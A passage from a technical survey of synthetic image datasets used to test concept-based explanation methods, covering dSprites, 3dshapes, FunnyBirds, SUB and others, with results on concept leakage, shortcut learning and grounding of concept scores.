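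| Size | 6 | 8 |
| Rotation | 40 angles over a full turn | 15 angles from −30° to 30° |
| Position | 32 horizontal, 32 vertical | not varied |
| Colour | white only | 10 each for object, wall and floor |
| Total images | 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 | 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000 |

The dSprites values come from *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), and the 3dshapes values come from *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018). Burgess and Kim number the four solid objects without naming them, so the names used here come from *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition* (2022). A different dataset, whose scenes contain several objects, is also called "3D shapes".

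### Disentanglement, the original purpose

Matthey and colleagues describe dSprites as a "unit test" for models that learn without labels, and neither it nor 3dshapes was originally made to test explanations. Such a model compresses each image into a short list of numbers. The list is disentangled if each number follows one factor, so that moving a heart sideways changes one number but not those for size and rotation. The model never sees the factor values during training, and testers use them afterwards to check its list.

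Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Disentanglement all you need?* that concepts are the factors of variation that people can interpret, which would make dSprites and 3dshapes a natural choice for testing concept methods too. Schwalbe points out that disentanglement methods look for independent factors, whether or not people have words for them, while the concepts people use often depend on each other, as "mustache" and "male" do in CelebA. Researchers still use both sets for their original purpose of testing disentanglement methods, for example in *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025).

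### Turning factors into a concept test

A concept test needs concepts, a task label and a choice of images, and the tester has to supply all three.

Many concept methods accept only yes-or-no concepts, so testers often turn each value of a factor into its own concept. The five factors that vary in dSprites become 3 + 6 + 40 + 32 + 32 = 113 concepts, and five of them are true of each image. A model that always answers "absent" is right on 108 of the 113, or 96%. For 3dshapes it would be right on 51 of 57, or 89%. The original factors are perfectly balanced, but splitting them creates the same problem with rare concepts that CelebA has.

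Splitting also allows a model to predict that an object is both a square and a heart. Kazhdan and colleagues avoid this with a CBM that has a separate group of outputs for each factor, so it predicts only one shape. A tester could also avoid it by using broader concepts, such as "heart", "large" (the three biggest sizes) and "left" (the first 16 horizontal positions), and setting the task label to 1 if the object is a heart on the left. This rule gives the label 1 to 6 × 40 × 16 × 32 = 122,880 images, a sixth of the set. The rule doesn't use size, so a correct explanation of a network that follows it should mention shape and position but not size.

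The last choice is which combinations to include. Suppose the tester draws 1,000 hearts and 1,000 other shapes, in one of three mixtures:

| Large hearts | Small hearts | Large others | Small others | Correlation of "heart" with "large" | "Heart" accuracy of a model that sees only size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 50% |
| 900 | 100 | 100 | 900 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 100% |

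In the last mixture, "large and on the left" gives the same label as "heart and on the left" for every image, so neither concept accuracy nor task accuracy can show which rule the network uses. Testing the network on the omitted images can show this, because a small heart on the left has the label 1, but a network that relies on size will output 0.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran this kind of test on dSprites after adding four colours, which raised the total to 2,949,120 images. They trained networks on three classes in which colour, size, shape and rotation always changed together, so any one of the four was enough to classify every training image correctly. They then tested the networks on all combinations. The networks' answers matched colour almost 100% of the time and, for two of the three types of network, matched each of the other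 factors only 33.3% of the time, the chance rate for three classes. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour, the networks used size instead. A network can therefore score perfectly on a "shape" task without using shape, and it is more likely to do so if the images also differ in colour.

Testers can also link factors more loosely. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) redraws the sample so that size, angle and position depend on the shape. For instance, squares appear only at horizontal positions between 0.5 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports a study of 4,260 models in which existing disentanglement methods failed to separate correlated factors. Good results on the complete sets, where no factors are correlated, probably overstate how well those methods would do on photographs.

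### Extracting concepts from a trained network

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, used dSprites to test a method that recovers concepts from a network already trained for a task. They kept every second position and every fifth rotation, which left 3 × 6 × 8 × 16 × 16 = 36,864 images. They trained one network to classify shape and another to classify the combination of shape and size (18 classes), and both reached 100% accuracy on test images. Because the rule behind each task is known, they could say which concepts each network must have learned, which they could not do for a network trained on CUB.

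Kazhdan and colleagues' method, CME, starts from 100 images with concept labels. For each concept, it fits a predictor at every layer of the network and keeps the one that works best. A small decision tree or logistic regression then predicts the network's output from the predicted concepts. They measured fidelity, the share of test images on which this model's output matches the network's. They compared CME with Net2Vec, an older method that fits yes-or-no predictors to the averaged activations of a single layer.

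| Task | Fidelity of CME | Fidelity of Net2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100.0% | 24.5% |
| Shape and size | 99.3% | 38.3% |

CME also predicted shape and size accurately when the task required them, and did poorly on concepts the task did not require. Kazhdan and colleagues take both results as signs that CME had correctly extracted the information the networks had learned. The Net2Vec figures are harder to trust. Guessing among three equally common shapes would give 33%, so a result of 24.5% suggests a problem in fitting the method, beyond any weakness in the method itself.

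The same study gives a good reason not to rely on average concept accuracy. If a model gets shape right on 90% of images and size right on 90%, but never gets both wrong on the same image, then it gets one of them wrong on 20% of images. Its accuracy on a task that needs both concepts cannot exceed 80%, although its average concept accuracy is 90%.

### Concept methods against disentanglement methods

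In the 2021 comparison, Kazhdan and colleagues tested CBMs and CME alongside disentanglement models. They reused the 36,864 dSprites images and reduced 3dshapes to 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 7 = 14,000 images. The main disentanglement model was weakly supervised, learning from pairs of images that differ in only a few factors.

The first experiment varied the number of labels. Both the CBM and the weakly supervised model needed labels for almost 40% of the training images before their average concept accuracy passed 60%, although the CBM needed fewer labels overall. This is a poor result for such simple images. CME appears to need far fewer labels, but it starts from a network already trained on the task.

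They then tested how CME depends on that task, using three rules for dSprites:

- The label is the shape.
- The label records whether the shape is a heart.
- The label is 1 if exactly one of "heart" and "large" is true.

Under the third rule, the shape alone doesn't help predict the label, because half of the hearts and half of the other shapes have the label 1. With 500 labelled images, CME's task accuracy stayed high under all three rules, but its concept accuracy fell as the task depended less on the exact concept values. A network that only has to recognise hearts doesn't need to distinguish squares from ellipses. When an extraction method fails to find a concept, the reason may be that the network doesn't represent it clearly.

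The third experiment varied how much each concept changes the image, which Kazhdan and colleagues call the concept's loudness. Both versions of dSprites allowed four positions, but in one they were far apart (0, 10, 20 and 30) and in the other they were next to each other (0, 1, 2 and 3). With the widely spaced positions, the weakly supervised model was much worse at the other concepts. This model learns partly by reconstructing its input, so it gains most from getting the large differences right. The CBM was much less affected. Two papers that report results on dSprites with the same list of concepts may therefore have used tests of different difficulty.

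### Using hidden factors to detect leakage

When a dataset labels every factor, a tester can withhold some of the labels from the model and check whether its concept scores still contain information about those factors. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) did this with 3dshapes and MPI3D. MPI3D shows an object on a robot arm and has exact labels for photographs of a real arm as well as for computer-drawn images.

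On 3dshapes, the task was to name the object's shape, and the concepts were its colour and size. The colours of the floor and wall were hidden, and so was the angle. Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage as

share of uncertainty removed = I(N; Z | C) ÷ H(N)

Here N is a hidden factor, Z is the set of the model's concept scores, C is the set of true concept labels, and H(N) is the uncertainty about N before seeing anything. If the scores contain only information about the concepts, the result is 0%.

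The CBM predicted every concept correctly, yet its scores removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colours and 20.6% of the uncertainty about the angle. On MPI3D, its scores removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about the arm's horizontal position, again with 100% concept accuracy.

Every combination of factor values occurs once in 3dshapes, so an object's colour and size give no information about its shape. A model that used only those concepts would have to guess among four shapes, with an accuracy of about 25%. Two CBM variants that restrict what reaches the second half of the model scored 29.7%. The ordinary CBM scored 100%, so its colour and size scores must also have contained information about shape.

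A standard network trained only to name the shape still held information that removed 42.7% of the uncertainty about the angle. Networks evidently encode factors that their task does not need. CME's low accuracy on irrelevant concepts in the 2020 study may therefore mean that it missed concepts the network had encoded.

The newer SHAPES set, from *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), allows a similar calculation. Each image contains a square, circle, triangle or hexagon in one of four colours, on a background in one of the other three, which gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 classes. Small black polygons cover the image to make the task harder. The set has 10,000 training images, 2,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. The model receives labels for only five broad concepts: whether the shape is a polygon, whether its colour is light, whether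 its colour is dark, whether the background is light, and whether the background is dark.

If every colour counts as either light or dark, these concepts have only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. With 48 equally common classes, knowing all five values would be enough to name the right class at most 17% of the time (8 in 48). Hill and colleagues' CBM predicted the five concepts almost perfectly and got 78% of the classes right. Most of that accuracy must come from information in the scores beyond the five concepts.

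Hill and colleagues built the set to test whether such extra information can be useful. Their method searches a CEM's concept vectors for finer, unlabelled concepts, such as "square" within "polygon", and they check the results against the hidden labels for exact shapes and colours. The concepts it found had an average AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.88 for the same type of model trained without the discovered labels. On CUB, where the hidden concepts were the exact colours of bird parts, the figures were 0.85 and 0.81.

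### Rotations that look the same

The rotation labels in dSprites are exact, but some can't be determined from the image. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, and an ellipse looks the same after a half turn. If the rotated copies are indistinguishable, the best possible model identifies the rotation correctly for 25% of squares, 50% of ellipses and 100% of hearts, or about 58% overall. Matthey and colleagues state that all the images differ in their pixels, so some copies may differ slightly at the edges, but later papers treat these copies as repeats.

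*Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) keeps only rotations from 0° to 90°, which leaves 184,320 images. Scimeca and colleagues keep all the images but give matching rotations the same label. The two Kazhdan studies use a reduced set with eight angles around the full turn, so the 58% limit still applies and some of their rotation errors are unavoidable.

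Removing the repeats does not make dSprites easy. *DSReg* (2026) also limits rotation to a quarter turn, and reports that a linear readout of its model's representation captured only about 53% of the variation in the factors.

### From shapes to photographs

Once a tester has dealt with rotation, a failure on these sets is unlikely to come from the data. The labels are correct, the object is clearly visible, and there are hundreds of thousands of images. So when the CBM leaked on 3dshapes, the fault had to lie in the model or its training, not in annotation errors or hidden features like those in bird photos.

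A success on dSprites or 3dshapes is much weaker evidence, because the images leave out most of what makes photographs difficult. They vary in five or six factors, while the usual version of CUB has 112 concepts. They have no natural background for a network to use as a shortcut, and their labels have no errors for a method to correct unless the tester adds some.

The independence of the factors also rules out some tests. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, studied whether models learn that concepts such as "grey wings" and "grey tail" go together. For dSprites, they wrote each image's concepts as a binary number and used that number as the task label. They sampled images from ten combinations of concepts, but the concepts were still only weakly correlated, which left too little structure for a model to find.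 Even a baseline computed directly from the concept labels gave unstable results. After they flipped 1% of the labels, the baseline's agreement with its earlier list of most similar concepts was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.97 on CUB.

Two of the methods above mostly lost their advantage when tested on photographs. CME beat Net2Vec by more than 60 points on both dSprites tasks, but by only 0.6 points on CUB (74.4% against 73.8%). Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that Net2Vec caught up because CUB's concepts are already binary and the bird network has many more layers in which to learn them.

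To reduce leakage, Almudévar and colleagues proposed a penalty that pulls each concept score towards a fixed value for its label. At its strongest setting, the penalty cut leakage to 0.0% on both 3dshapes and MPI3D. They also tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, using concepts that a language model proposed. There, the same setting reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

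## Synthetic images made to test explanations

dSprites and 3dshapes have exact labels but no task, so each tester has to invent one. Several later sets come with a task, and their designers chose it so that they would know in advance what a correct explanation looks like.

Designers of synthetic images can write the rule that turns concepts into the task label, as testers do with dSprites. They can also change one concept and leave the rest of the picture alone. For example, if they change a blue jay's crown from blue to yellow, the score for "yellow crown" should rise and the score for "blue crown" should fall.

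### SCDB: imitation skin lesions

Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, introduced the Simple Concept DataBase (SCDB). They wanted a set that shares one difficulty of skin images, where the signs of disease overlap. Each picture has a large coloured shape on a black background, which stands for the lesion. Smaller, semi-transparent shapes inside it stand for the signs a dermatologist looks for. There are two classes:

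- **C1:** hexagon and star; or ellipse and star; or triangle, ellipse and "starmarker".
- **C2:** pentagon and tripod; or star and tripod; or rectangle, star and starmarker.

These rules use eight of the ten concepts. The other two, a cross and a line, appear at random, regardless of class. More shapes appear outside the lesion as distractions. The set has 7,500 images for the classification task and another 6,000 for fitting concepts. Each concept in an image has a mask, the smallest circle that encloses the shape.

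Lucieri and colleagues trained three networks, which classified 93.5% to 97.5% of the test images correctly. Linear concept classifiers fitted to the networks' activations, the same kind that produce CAVs, were right 72.8% to 85.7% of the time. Concept accuracy was highest for the simplest network and lowest for the most complex, but in the paper's text the researchers draw the opposite conclusion from these figures.

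They then tried to locate each concept in the image. One method slides a black patch across the image and records how far the concept score falls. Two others use gradients, which estimate how much each pixel affects the score. On average, the best maps from the patch method covered 68% of a concept's circle, and the best from the two gradient methods covered 38% and 36%. Using circles probably favours the patch method, because most of the circle around a thin line is empty and a map that traced the line exactly would cover little of it.

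The rules also allow a network to do quite well by using a shortcut, treating any tripod as a sign of C2. A star with a tripod means C2, and two of the three C1 combinations include a star, so a tripod can never appear in those two. If a network used this shortcut, an explanation based only on the tripod would describe the network correctly even though it contradicted the designer's rule.

### FunnyBirds: taking parts away

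Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *FunnyBirds* (2023), measure how a network's output changes when part of the object disappears. Their program adds five parts to a neutral bird body, choosing from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. They picked 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random as invented species. Lighting, viewpoint and background objects vary between images. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, and a human expert named the right species in 97.4% of the test images.

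The FunnyBirds program removes a beak by rendering the same bird without one, because painting over the beak would itself affect the network's output. The training images also include birds with missing parts. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label treats all of them as equally likely.

The test protocol turns every explanation into an importance value for each part. For a heat map, this can be the total heat inside the beak, the tail and so on. A part counts as important if it has at least a certain share of the total. Hesse and colleagues then score the explanation on three qualities, each from 0 to 1:

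| Quality | Check | Result for a good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Compare the important parts with sets of parts that are enough to identify the species | They cover one of these sets |
| Completeness | Remove every part not marked important | The prediction stays the same |
| Completeness | Remove every part marked important | The prediction changes |
| Completeness | Find parts and background objects whose removal lowers the species score by less than 5% | None of them is marked important |
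| Correctness | Remove one part at a time and rank the parts by the fall in the species score | The explanation ranks them in the same order |
| Contrastivity | Explain the scores of two other species that each share two different parts with the bird | Each explanation highlights the parts shared with that species |

The correctness score is ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the explanation's ranking of the parts and their ranking by the effect of removing them. Suppose removing the beak lowers the model's score most, followed by the tail, wings, feet and eyes. An explanation that ranks the parts in the same order has a correctness score of 1. If it swaps the beak and the tail, ρ is 0.9 and the correctness score is 0.95. If it reverses the order, the correctness score is 0.

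The protocol also reports the network's accuracy and the share of background objects that it ignores. Without these figures, a network that reacted to the whole image could get a good score for a heat map that highlights everything.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. BagNet, which classifies small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, had the highest average score across the three qualities, at 0.90. Every method they examined was weak on correctness. The methods tended to find the important parts but could not rank them reliably. The general-purpose methods also scored higher on the network VGG16 than on ResNet-50, and their order changed from network to network.

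Knowing where every part is also makes it possible to check explanations that are not heat maps. ProtoPNet explains a prediction by matching a patch of the test image to a similar patch from a training image. The two patches shared a body part in only 510 of 1,000 matches. About 26% of the test patches touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% covered four or five parts, which made those explanations barely local. Another method shows which regions to swap between two pictures to change the predicted species. For two birds in the same pose that differed in a single part, it produced an average of 1.65 swaps between regions with no part in common.

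FunnyBirds is also useful for testing concept models, partly because nobody has seen its birds before. In a comparison by Yan and colleagues, a label-free CBM, which gets its concepts from pretrained models instead of human labels, reached a task accuracy of 76% on CUB but only 20% on FunnyBirds. A sequential CBM reached 80% and 64%, respectively, and their own model reached 86% and 95%. The label-free model probably depends on what its pretrained parts have learned about real birds, which helps little with invented ones.

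The birds look like toys, but when Hesse and colleagues added textured parts and real background photographs, their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. They still recommend testing on natural images too. The parts are also easy to tell apart, so the set is of little use for testing explanations of subtle concepts, such as a slightly curved beak.

### Robots and Sudoku boards

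FunnyBirds shows whether an explanation fits a network. Skirzyński and colleagues built their two generators to find out why concept models fail, so they made both the images and the labels adjustable.

The first generator draws robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. A robot has nine body parts. Seven have two versions each, the feet have ten and the hands have six, which gives 2⁷ × 10 × 6 = 7,680 robots. The type depends on a score. In the main experiments, a closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae and triangular ears add 6 each, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3, elbows subtract 2, and every robot loses a further 16.5. Then

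probability of Glorp = σ(4.2 × score)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Take a robot whose only positive features are a closed mouth, a round body and pointy feet. Its score is 20 − 16.5 = 3.5, so it is almost certainly a Glorp. With knees, the score is 0.5 and the probability 89%. With knees and elbows, it is −1.5 and the robot is almost certainly a Drent.

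A tester can change this rule, make a concept rare, or leave some kinds of feet out of the training data. Lower resolution makes small parts such as knees hard to see. The generator can also delete concept labels, either completely at random or three times as often when the concept is present as when it is absent. The second setting imitates annotators who overlook concepts.

In the main demonstration, the training images contained six of the ten kinds of feet and the test images contained all ten. An ordinary network with no concepts reached 88% accuracy. The CBMs learned from different lists of concepts, and Skirzyński and colleagues then corrected the concepts of those robots whose predicted type was likely to change:

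| Concept list | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| The seven concepts available from the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Twelve concepts an annotator would list from the training images | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same twelve, labelled by a vision-language model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Twelve concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

The second list has a separate concept for each of the six kinds of feet in the training images, instead of one concept for "pointy". A robot with an unfamiliar foot has the value 0 for all six, so even the correct values don't show whether its foot is pointy. With every concept corrected, the CBM classified 77% of these robots and 92% of the others correctly. With the first list, the figures were 91% and 93%.

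CEMs can carry information beyond the listed concepts, but this did not solve the problem. A simple classifier trained on the CEM's vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet told pointy from flat 99% of the time. When trained on robots with familiar feet instead, it was right for only 30% to 90% of the robots with unfamiliar feet. The vectors contained the information in a form that the CEM's second half had not learned to use.

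Surprisingly, true values made the models in the last two rows of the table worse. Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections with the model's own answers rounded to 0 or 1, so no concept switched between present and absent. For the list written by a language model, accuracy on the corrected robots fell by 7.8 points, the same as with the true values. These CBMs had been relying on leakage in the exact scores, which any correction removed.

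They found a similar contrast on real images. On Derm7pt, correcting all the concepts that clinicians had labelled raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%, while correcting a label-free CBM lowered it slightly, from 69.7% to 68.8%. On 25 species of CUB, correcting concepts with the workers' original answers raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% for the model with human labels and lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% for the label-free CBM. The CUB figures come from a single run.

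Two smaller experiments concern the robots' knees, which the CBM could not detect. In the first, a simulated expert and a language model each corrected concepts with about 80% accuracy. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would bring, while the language model's achieved 11%. The language model's answers about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, were no better than guesses. Swapping only the two sets of answers about knees also swapped the results. In the second experiment, a constraint stopped the CBM from counting knees as evidence for a Drent. This raised accuracy before correction but reduced the gain from correcting every concept from about 8 points to 1 or 2.

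The second generator makes Sudoku boards. Each of the 27 concepts records whether one row, column or block contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 24% of boards have at least one wrong concept, rising to 56% if each is wrong 3% of the time.

In the Sudoku test, a model answers only when it is confident enough to be right 99% of the time, and leaves the other boards to a person. The CBM handled 80% of the boards alone when the images were sharp and 59% when they were blurred, although blurring made each concept detector only a few points less accurate. An ordinary network handled under 5% in both cases. Skirzyński and colleagues think this is because it has to learn the whole rule at once. The comparison somewhat favors the CBM, because its detectors come with the board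 already divided into rows, columns and blocks. All the models also receive the output of a separate digit reader, so the test is of little use for studying how a network finds concepts in pixels.

The same boards can be used to test how wrong task labels affect accuracy. When 30% of the training boards had the wrong label, the ordinary network lost about 20 points of accuracy and the CBM lost about 5. A CBM that was given the validity rule instead of learning it lost no accuracy.

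Skirzyński and colleagues intend the generators for diagnosing models rather than ranking them, and warn that the accuracies may be higher than on real data. The causes they identify are more likely to apply to real data than the exact accuracies are.

### SUB: real species with one attribute replaced

To use the pictures of robots or invented birds, a tester has to train a new model. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) wanted to test models already trained on CUB, so they needed realistic pictures of CUB's species with one attribute changed. Their dataset, *SUB*, contains 38,400 such pictures, all made with the image generator FLUX.

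FLUX is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and, guided by a text prompt, repeatedly predicts which part of the picture is noise and removes some of it. It draws familiar things well but has trouble with unfamiliar combinations. When Bader and colleagues asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, FLUX drew a normal blue jay.

Their solution, Tied Diffusion Guidance, generates two pictures side by side from the same starting noise. One prompt asks for a blue jay with a yellow crown. The other asks for "a bird" with a yellow crown, which FLUX can draw easily. At each step, the method compares the two noise predictions, ε₁ and ε₂, at every position i:

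- If they are among the most similar, both pictures use the average, (ε₁ᵢ + ε₂ᵢ) ÷ 2.
- Otherwise, each picture keeps its own prediction.

The share of positions that use the average is η. It starts at 1, so the two pictures develop identically at first and the yellow crown can take hold in both. It then falls according to

η = ((t − t_min) ÷ (t_max − t_min))¹⁰

where t runs down from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture). For colours, t_max is 0.9 and t_min is 0.2. At t = 0.8, η is already down to about 0.21, and halfway between the two limits it is about 0.001. The blue jay's other features can then develop separately. At the end, the method discards the helper picture.

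Patterns and beak shapes are harder to transfer than colours, so the helper for these is a particular species, such as a brown thrasher for a spotted breast or a hummingbird for a needle-shaped bill.

### From 1,485 pairs to 768

Many of the pictures still came out wrong, and most of the work on SUB went into removing them:

1. **Species.** FLUX drew 20 pictures of each CUB species, and a bird classifier tried to name them. Bader and colleagues kept the 33 species for which it was right every time.
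2. **Attributes.** A vision-language model answered multiple-choice questions about real CUB photographs. They kept the 45 attributes it could identify with at least 90% accuracy. Combining these with the 33 species gives 1,485 pairs.
3. **Pictures.** They generated 500 pictures per pair. The same vision-language model checked each for the new attribute, and they kept the 50 correct ones with the highest confidence. Pairs with fewer than 50 correct pictures dropped out, which left 831.
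4. **People.** Four volunteers judged 40 pictures per attribute. Bader and colleagues dropped any attribute that was clearly present in under 90% of them. They also removed single pairs with too many other changes, and those in which the species already had the attribute.

The final set has 32 target attributes in 768 pairs, with 50 pictures each. The paper's abstract mentions 45 concepts, but that was the number of candidates before the pictures were checked. Bader and colleagues give the number as 32 on their group's website.

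The volunteers judged 98.9% of the labels correct for the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual 112 CUB concepts. For the same attributes, the CUB workers' answers matched the species' lists only 57.5% of the time. The 57.5% figure is well below the 82% agreement for all 112 concepts, probably because it leaves out the many easy cases in which an attribute is absent.

The filtering favours pictures in which the new attribute is obvious, at least to a vision-language model. SUB is therefore probably easier than a random sample of altered birds, which makes failures on it more serious.

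### The two scores and the first results

SUB measures two things:

S⁺ = share of pictures in which the model reports the new attribute as present

S⁻ = share of pictures in which the model reports the replaced attribute as absent

For the blue jay, S⁺ measures how often a model correctly predicts that "yellow crown" is present, and S⁻ measures how often it correctly predicts that "blue crown" is absent. A model that guesses with equal probability scores 50% on both, which is the chance level Bader and colleagues use. The scores have to be read together, because a model that always predicts "absent" gets 0% on S⁺ and 100% on S⁻. CBMs can be tested only on the 17 shared attributes.

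| Model | S⁺ | S⁻ | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| CBM, joint | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| CBM with a separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 79.4% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| CBM, independent, instance-level labels | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| CBM, joint, instance-level labels | 27.1% | 67.1% | 86.0% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

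Every model scored below 50% on S⁺, while people choosing among the attribute's possible values picked the new one 94% of the time. Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the species instead of detecting them in the image. In their opening example, a CBM shown the yellow-crowned blue jay predicted exactly the same concepts as for an ordinary blue jay.

Most CUB concepts are absent from most birds, so a model should lean towards predicting "absent". It is therefore more informative to compare S⁺ with 100% − S⁻, the rate at which the model still predicts the replaced attribute, than with the coin-toss level. The independent CBM predicted the new attribute in 41% of pictures and the old one in 48%, even though only the new one was visible. For the joint CBM, the figures were 34% and 46%.

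The CEM did much better by this measure, at 46% and 13%. However, its concept accuracy on CUB was only 81.3%, barely above that of the CBM with separate networks, which hardly ever predicted that an attribute was present. This CEM had evidently not learned the species' lists well, which may be why it relied on them less.

Training on the workers' original answers instead of CUB's class-level labels did not raise S⁺. Four other CBMs, trained on labels that reflected the annotators' certainty, detected the new attribute in only 6% to 13% of pictures.

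Bader and colleagues also tested six vision-language models, including CLIP, which many newer concept models use to recognise concepts without human labels. These models chose one attribute from the whole group or "none", so chance is 9.3% for S⁺ and 90.7% for S⁻. They found the new attribute in 39% to 47% of pictures, far more often than chance, but chose the replaced attribute in 18% to 27%, two to three times as often as chance. Training on very large collections evidently helps, but the models still tend to choose the attribute the species normally has.

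### The November 2026 retest

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with six models, each trained three times. Five had learned CUB's concepts with 95% or 96% accuracy. The sixth, MCBM, which is Almudévar and colleagues' model with a penalty on leakage, reached 72%.

| Model | S⁺ (new attribute reported) | S⁻ | Replaced attribute still reported |
|---|---|---|---|
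| CBM | 28.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| CEM | 32.6% | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| AR-CBM | 33.9% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| SCBM, global | 30.7% | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| SCBM, amortised | 33.9% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| MCBM | 32.9% | 58.9% | 41.1% |

All six models predicted the replaced attribute more often than the visible one. The CEM, now with 96% concept accuracy on CUB, no longer had its advantage from the first study. The MCBM's S⁺ is unreliable because it had a standard deviation of 18 points over the three runs.

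AR-CBM and the two versions of SCBM pass only yes-or-no concept values to the second half of the model, and Alshami and colleagues measured almost no leakage in them. These three models did no better than the others on SUB, so preventing leakage does not by itself make a model use the bird's crown.

### Is the style of the pictures to blame?

SUB's pictures are generated and may differ from CUB's photographs in lighting, texture or background. A network trained on real photographs could fail on them because of these differences alone. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* that generated concept pictures may contain visual flaws and often vary less than real ones.

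The checks by Bader and colleagues partly address this. The volunteers' answers show that the new attributes are visible, so the low scores can't be due to pictures that fail to show them. The bird classifier made no mistakes on 20 pictures of each chosen species, which suggests that FLUX's style does not stop a network from recognising a bird. But that classifier was not one of the tested CBMs, and the team chose those species because the classifier succeeded on them.

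The checks also show that more than one attribute sometimes changed. For 6 of the 33 species, people recognised the original bird in at most half of the pictures. Bader and colleagues reply that the test only needs the new attribute to be present in an unusual combination. That is reasonable for S⁺ but less convincing for S⁻, since a model may stop predicting a blue crown because the bird no longer looks like a blue jay.

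The direction of the errors is better evidence. An unfamiliar style might make a network's predictions about crowns less certain in general, but it doesn't obviously explain why the network would predict the missing blue crown instead of the visible yellow one. A network that infers the crown from the species would make this mistake. The same models also locate concepts poorly on real CUB photographs.

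In *What You See Is What You Certify*, Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) held 10 of the 50 FunnyBirds species out of training, while making sure that every beak, tail and other part still appeared in the remaining 40. The same program rendered all the pictures, so they did not differ in style, and only the combinations of parts were new. On familiar species, a joint CBM identified each part correctly 94% to 99% of the time. On the new species, its accuracy fell to 81% for wings, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails.

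Ngo and colleagues had the models output a species only when the predicted parts matched exactly one of the 50. On the held-out species, 93% of the CBM's predictions and 94% of the CEM's were wrong, and nearly all the wrong predictions were species from the training set. Some pictures lacked parts, which could have caused errors, but 90% of the CBM's predictions were still wrong on complete birds. A model that predicted each part from its own small crop, without the rest of the bird, was wrong only 0.4% of the time. The parts were therefore recognisable, and the errors came from predicting them from the rest of the bird.

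The same failure occurs with real photographs. Ngo and colleagues report that 99.8% of such answers were wrong on traffic signs with new combinations of features, and that reading the parts separately reduced that share only to 67%.

Image style is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the failures on SUB, though it may account for some of them. A simple control would measure its effect by running the same CBMs on generated pictures of unaltered birds and comparing their concept accuracy with that on real photographs of the same species. Bader and colleagues do not report this comparison. Astolfi and colleagues make a similar one for CAVs, fitting one CAV on generated pictures of a concept and another on real pictures of it, then measuring how similar the two directions are.

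## Testing where in the image a concept score comes from

SUB tests grounding by changing the bird, which requires generated images. With ordinary photographs, a tester can check grounding only if the dataset also records where each concept appears.

### Points and masks

CUB marks body parts with points, while three other sets outline parts with masks.

| Dataset | Location label | What the located concepts are |
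|---|---|---|
| CUB | One point on each of 15 body parts | Attributes of a part, such as "black wing" |
| CelebAMask-HQ | A mask for each part of the face | Attributes of a part, such as "wearing lipstick" |
| PartImageNet | A mask for each part of an object | The parts themselves, such as "car side mirror" |
| Pascal-Part | A mask for each part of an object | The parts themselves, such as "tail" |

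A tester using CUB or the face masks has to decide which part belongs to which concept. Saralajew and colleagues link wing concepts to the two wing points and use the nearest visible one. Yan and colleagues link lipstick to the lips and hair colours to the hair. CUB marks parts with points, which have no area, so a test on it also needs a rule for how close to a point counts as correct.

PartImageNet and Pascal-Part need no such links, because each concept is an outlined part. Their labels also cover only what is visible in the photograph, so they avoid CUB's problem of recording a colour for a hidden tail. They can be used to test whether a "wing" score responds to wings, but not whether a "black wing" score responds to black.

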